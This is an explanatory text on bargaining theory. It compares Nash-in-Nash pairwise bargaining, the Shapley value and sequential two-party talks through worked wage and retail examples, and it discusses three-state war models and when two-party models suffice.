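Another way to keep one member from holding up everyone else is to negotiate in pairs. Ten firms can sign separate two-party contracts, and an analyst can model each pair's bargaining on its own, as economists routinely do when they study markets with a few large buyers and sellers. How well this works depends mainly on what happens to the other deals when one pair fails to agree.

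### Why modellers choose pairs

In many markets, firms negotiate in pairs. A hospital agrees prices with one insurer at a time, and a television channel does the same with cable companies. Lee, Whinston and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Structural empirical analysis of contracting in vertical markets*, add that antitrust law forbids most contracts between rivals, so competing hospitals usually can't sign a joint agreement with an insurer. The data economists use, such as wholesale prices, also come from contracts between two firms.

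Theorists also use two-party models because they are easier to solve. When two bargainers alternate offers, the game has a unique equilibrium, and neither can form a coalition against the other. Gomes (1999), in *A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions*, complains that existing three-player theories have at least one of three faults: they give no solution for some games, too many for others, or solutions that are counter-intuitive or intractable. Pairwise models also require specifying fewer payoffs, as they do in games of learning.

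These authors don't give chaos as a reason for using two-party models. It is a possible reason, but their work provides no evidence that anyone uses the models because of it. It would also be an odd reason in this field, because the negotiators in these models don't learn by trial and error.

### Nash-in-Nash

Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky introduced the main pairwise method in 1988. Each pair divides the gain from its own deal by Nash's two-player rule and takes all other deals as given. No pair wants to change its deal while the others stay the same, so the deals also form a Nash equilibrium, hence the name "Nash-in-Nash". *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2019) calls the method a workhorse of applied research. The US communications regulator used a similar model to assess the merger of Comcast and NBC.

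Suppose that, with all other deals in place, a deal is worth G to the buyer and costs the supplier C to fulfil. If they have equal bargaining power, the price p maximises

(G − p)(p − C), which gives p = (G + C)/2

Suppose a firm can hire two workers, Ann and Ben. It produces nothing without them, 60 with one and 100 with both. The workers lose nothing by working and have no other job offers. If Ben is already hired, Ann adds 40 and gets half of that, 20. Ben gets 20 by the same reasoning, and the firm keeps 60.

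This calculation assumes that if the firm's talks with Ann failed, Ben would go on working for 20. But Ben might renegotiate, since the firm now depends on him alone. The two would then split the output of 60 equally, leaving the firm with 30. If Ann and the firm take this into account, her wage w has to satisfy

100 − 2w − 30 = w

so both workers get 23.3. This is also their Shapley value, a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Ann adds 60 if she joins after the firm but before Ben, which happens in one order out of six. She adds 40 if she joins last, which happens in two, and nothing in the other three.

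If any one of the three could end the whole project by refusing, Nash's rule for three players applies, and each gets 33.3. The next table compares the methods for this firm and two others with different output.

| Wage per worker | Nash-in-Nash | Shapley value | Three-way equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One worker makes 60, two make 100** | 20 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| **One worker makes nothing, two make 100** | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
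| **One worker makes 60, two also make 60** | 0 if the firm hires both, 30 if it hires only one | 10 | 20 |

Nash-in-Nash requires the least information. For a firm with ten workers, an economist needs only the output of the full team and the output with each worker missing, which is 11 numbers. The Shapley value requires the output of all 1,024 possible teams, including many that nobody has observed.

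### Where the method fails

When both workers are essential, Nash-in-Nash gives them the entire output of 100 and leaves the firm with nothing. Each worker adds 100 if the other has already agreed, so each bargains with the firm over the same 100 and gets 50. With three essential workers, the firm would owe 150, more than the total output. Collard-Wexler and colleagues give the same example with a car maker and its parts suppliers.

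The problem arises because any worker can veto the whole project, yet the firm must pay those who sign even if another does not. One remedy is for the firm to pay only if all three workers sign. It then owes nothing if one deal fails, so its gain from each deal is 100 − 3w. Setting this equal to the worker's gain, w, gives each worker 25 and leaves 25 for the firm, the same as an equal split among four.

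The method also performs badly when the firm needs only one worker. If it hires Ann alone, she gets 30, even though Ben is idle and would work for less. Lee and colleagues describe an equivalent case in which a retailer can buy the same product from either of two manufacturers. One manufacturer can get half the profit because, under Nash-in-Nash, the retailer can't use the other's offer as a threat. Kate Ho and Robin Lee have proposed a version that allows this threat, and the retailer then keeps all the profit. The Shapley value only partly solves the problem, since it still gives each worker 10.

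For the original firm, where one worker makes 60 and two make 100, Nash-in-Nash is more reasonable. It also explains why Ann and Ben might want to form a union. If they bargain together, the firm would lose the full 100 without them, so they get 50 in total instead of 40. Economists apply the same reasoning to hospital mergers. An insurer can lose more from dropping two nearby hospitals at once than the sum of its losses from dropping each one alone, so a merged pair can charge more. Collard-Wexler and colleagues point out that a model in which each deal's value is independent of the others would typically fail to predict this price increase. Studying each pair in isolation is therefore cruder than Nash-in-Nash.

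### Can one firm bargain as if it were several?

Economists used to justify Nash-in-Nash by assuming that a firm sends a separate representative to each negotiation and that these representatives can't talk to one another, although real firms do coordinate. Collard-Wexler and colleagues therefore extended Rubinstein's alternating offers to many buyers and sellers, each of whom can coordinate all its own negotiations. In one round, every buyer makes private offers to all the sellers it hasn't yet signed with, and in the next the sellers make the offers. After each round, everyone learns what happened.

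They proved that when rounds are short, agreeing immediately at close to the Nash-in-Nash prices is an equilibrium, provided that each deal is worth making and the partners aren't too complementary. The last condition holds if losing any group of partners costs a firm at least as much as the sum of its losses from losing each one separately. The first example meets this condition, because losing both workers costs the firm 100, while the separate losses add up to only 80.

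Two essential workers don't meet this condition, because the losses from removing each one separately add up to 200. The equilibrium still holds, since the firm can just afford to pay each worker 50. With three essential workers it fails, because the firm would rather hire nobody than lose 50.

Collard-Wexler and colleagues showed, without assuming stationary strategies, that if all remaining deals always form at once, whatever has happened before, the prices must be close to Nash-in-Nash. A worker who refuses a bad offer is the only one left without a deal in the next round, and faces the firm in Rubinstein's two-player game. Nobody can reward or punish the refusal by changing the plan for everyone else, as Shaked's three bargainers could, because the other deals are already done.

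Delay is possible when deals harm outsiders. Suppose Ann and Ben can make a deal worth 1 to each, and Cara and Dan can do the same, but each deal lowers the payoff of each member of the other pair by 10. In one equilibrium, both pairs sign at once and everyone ends up with −9. All four would do better by jointly agreeing not to sign, but only two-party deals are available. In another equilibrium, nobody ever signs, because each pair expects the other to respond to a deal by making its own. An analyst who looked at either pair alone would predict an immediate agreement that benefits both members.

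These results apply to one-off payments that don't affect how the firms behave afterwards. Many real contracts set a price per unit, which affects what consumers pay and how much rivals sell. Economists often use Nash-in-Nash for these contracts too, but the theorem gives less support for doing so.

### When each deal hurts the other partners

Secret two-party deals can reduce the combined profit of everyone who signs them. Lee and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sells through several retailers. In Cournot's market from earlier, where the price is 100 − Q and each unit costs 10 to make, the manufacturer and retailers would together earn the most by selling 45 units. But the manufacturer and any one retailer can gain by secretly adding a few units, because the other retailers bear part of the fall in price. If every pair reasons this way, each retailer buys as much as a Cournot firm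 would produce.

| | 1 retailer | 2 retailers | 4 retailers | 9 retailers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Units sold** | 45 | 60 | 72 | 81 |
| **Price to consumers** | 55 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| **Joint profit** | 2,025 | 1,800 | 1,296 | 729 |

A model of the manufacturer and a single retailer would get the price badly wrong. Nash-in-Nash predicts these quantities correctly if the contracts are secret and each retailer assumes the others' contracts haven't changed. If the manufacturer instead makes take-it-or-leave-it offers that all the retailers can see, it sells only 45 units, because a retailer that saw a rival being offered more would pay less for its own share.

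Consumers take no part in either kind of negotiation, but they gain from the secrecy. Outsiders can also lose, as in Lee and colleagues' example of a manufacturer that pays retailers to sign exclusive contracts. Each signature makes it less likely that a cheaper competitor will enter the market, which harms the competitor, consumers and the retailers who haven't signed. A model that counts only the two signatories' payoffs may correctly predict that they will sign, but it can't show whether the deal is good for the market.

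The assumption that other deals stay fixed can also be impossible to believe. Suppose a manufacturer can make ten units and is expected to sell four to each of two retailers. If it offers one of them seven, that retailer can't sensibly believe the other will still get four.

### One pair after another

Pairs can also negotiate in sequence. In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Suh and Wen (2006) let n players divide a sum through n − 1 two-person sessions, each following Rubinstein's rules. When two players agree, one leaves with the agreed share and the other goes on to the next session. The sequence has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the shares approach Nash's n-player solution as the discount factor approaches one.

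To see why, suppose Ann and Ben meet first to divide £100, and whoever accepts an offer leaves. The one who stays then splits the rest equally with Cara. If the one who leaves takes x, the one who stays ends up with (100 − x)/2. Ben can refuse Ann's offer and make his own, in which case she would be the one to leave. When waiting costs almost nothing, he will accept only if leaving is about as good as staying, so

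x = (100 − x)/2

and all three get £33.33. Two-party talks have reproduced the three-party result, without the indeterminacy that arises when Ann needs Ben's and Cara's consent at the same time.

The rule about who leaves strongly affects the split. If Ben always leaves instead, whoever makes the offer, Ann gains only 50p from each pound he gives up, because she has to share it with Cara. The product of Ann's and Ben's gains is largest when Ben takes £50, which leaves £25 each for Ann and Cara.

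The players could also negotiate over this rule. Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Protocol*, found that when sufficiently patient players do so, there are several equilibria, some of which waste part of the money. So breaking the talks into pairs restores a unique prediction only if something outside the talks fixes the procedure. Like Krishna and Serrano's exit rule, this approach also doesn't suit a treaty that needs every signature.

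### Wars among three states

In international relations, the standard theory of why wars happen is a two-party model. War is costly, so there is always some settlement that both states prefer to fighting. If they fight anyway, the theory's explanation is hidden information or the inability to make binding promises. But Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that three states may fight even if they know everything about one another and keep every promise.

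In Gallop's model, three states disagree about a policy, which is a point on a line. The winner of a war sets the policy at its favourite point, and each state's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. In one of his examples, rescaled here, State A wants a policy of 0, State B wants 10 and State C wants 100. B is three times as strong as each of the others. Fighting itself is as bad for A and C as moving the policy 10 points further from their favourite, and as bad for B as moving it 50 points further.

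| States involved | Policies that all of them prefer to war |
|---|---|
| **A and B** | 0 to 17.5 |
| **A and C** | 40 to 60 |
| **B and C** | 22.5 to 82.5 |
| **A, B and C** | none |

Any two of these states could settle if the third didn't exist. With all three, C would attack A rather than accept a policy below 40, because a war between them would lead to an average policy of 50 and cost C 10. A would attack B rather than accept a policy above 36, because that war, which C would join, would lead to an average policy of 26 and cost A 10. No policy is both at most 36 and at least 40, so at least one state always prefers to fight.

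This isn't because a mediator made a poor proposal. Gallop assumes that the states receive a peaceful offer whenever an acceptable one exists.

A third state can also prevent a war. In another of his examples, A would attack B if C stayed out, but the prospect of C joining makes A willing to accept a compromise. Of 6,888,000 simulated combinations of strengths, costs and preferred policies, 75,051 (about 1%) ended in war. This percentage depends on which values Gallop chose to simulate, so it isn't an estimate of how often real disputes become wars. In the historical data he cites, 15% of militarised disputes with more than two states escalated to war, compared with 2% of those with two. More serious disputes may attract more participants, so the comparison is weak evidence for his mechanism.

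The subject of the dispute also matters. If the three states are dividing something, such as territory, rather than setting a common policy, there is always a division they all prefer to war. The kind of dispute makes no difference in a two-state model, so an analyst who has studied only pairs would have no reason to ask about it.

### When two parties are enough

A two-party model can be exactly right when one relationship is much more valuable than the others. Burguet and Caminal (2012), in *Simultaneous Nash Bargaining with Consistent Beliefs*, worked out what happens when three people can each negotiate with both of the others, but only one pair can make a deal. They criticise an earlier method in which Ann and Ben each assume that they will deal with Cara if their talks with each other fail, because both can't be right. In their own solution, all three people agree on how likely each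 deal is. The table shows this solution for three cases in which nobody gets anything without a deal.

| Value of a deal between Ann and Ben, Ann and Cara, Ben and Cara | Who makes a deal | What each gets if included |
|---|---|---|
| **100, 40, 30** | Ann and Ben | Ann 50, Ben 50 |
| **100, 70, 20** | Ann and Ben | Ann 70, Ben 30 |
| **100, 80, 60** | Ann and Ben (55%), Ann and Cara (27%), Ben and Cara (18%) | Ann 60, Ben 40, Cara 20 |

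A model of Ann and Ben alone would predict an even split every time. This is correct in the first case, and whenever neither deal with Cara is worth more than half as much as theirs. In the second case, it correctly predicts who makes a deal but not the terms, because Ann can threaten to make a deal with Cara instead. In the third, it may be wrong about who makes a deal.

Gomes identifies other situations in which three-party bargaining reduces to two-party deals. He lets players buy one another out and keep negotiating, and finds a unique stationary equilibrium. Sometimes two players form a natural pair, which joins first and then faces the third player as a single party. Suppose Ann and Ben can make 80 alone and 100 with Cara, while no other pair can make anything. Once Ann and Ben have joined, they split the extra 20 equally with Cara, so Ann and Ben get 45 each and Cara gets 10. Two successive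 two-party models describe this case well, but the analyst first has to know which pair will join.

In other situations, one pivotal player deals separately with each of the others, as an employer may do with two workers. But if no pair can make more than a third of what all three can make together, Gomes's solution is the three-way Nash split. The firm with two essential workers meets this condition, so each worker would get 33.3 under his solution, instead of 50 under Nash-in-Nash.

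The case for a two-party model is also strong when many parties form two blocs. In an extension of Gallop's model, allies are more likely to win than their combined strength would suggest. If this advantage is large enough, the three-state model becomes equivalent to a two-sided one, and a peaceful settlement always exists. If it is smaller, war remains possible. A modeller who treats an alliance, a union or a group of governments as one player therefore needs evidence that its members will stay together even when one of them could gain by acting alone.
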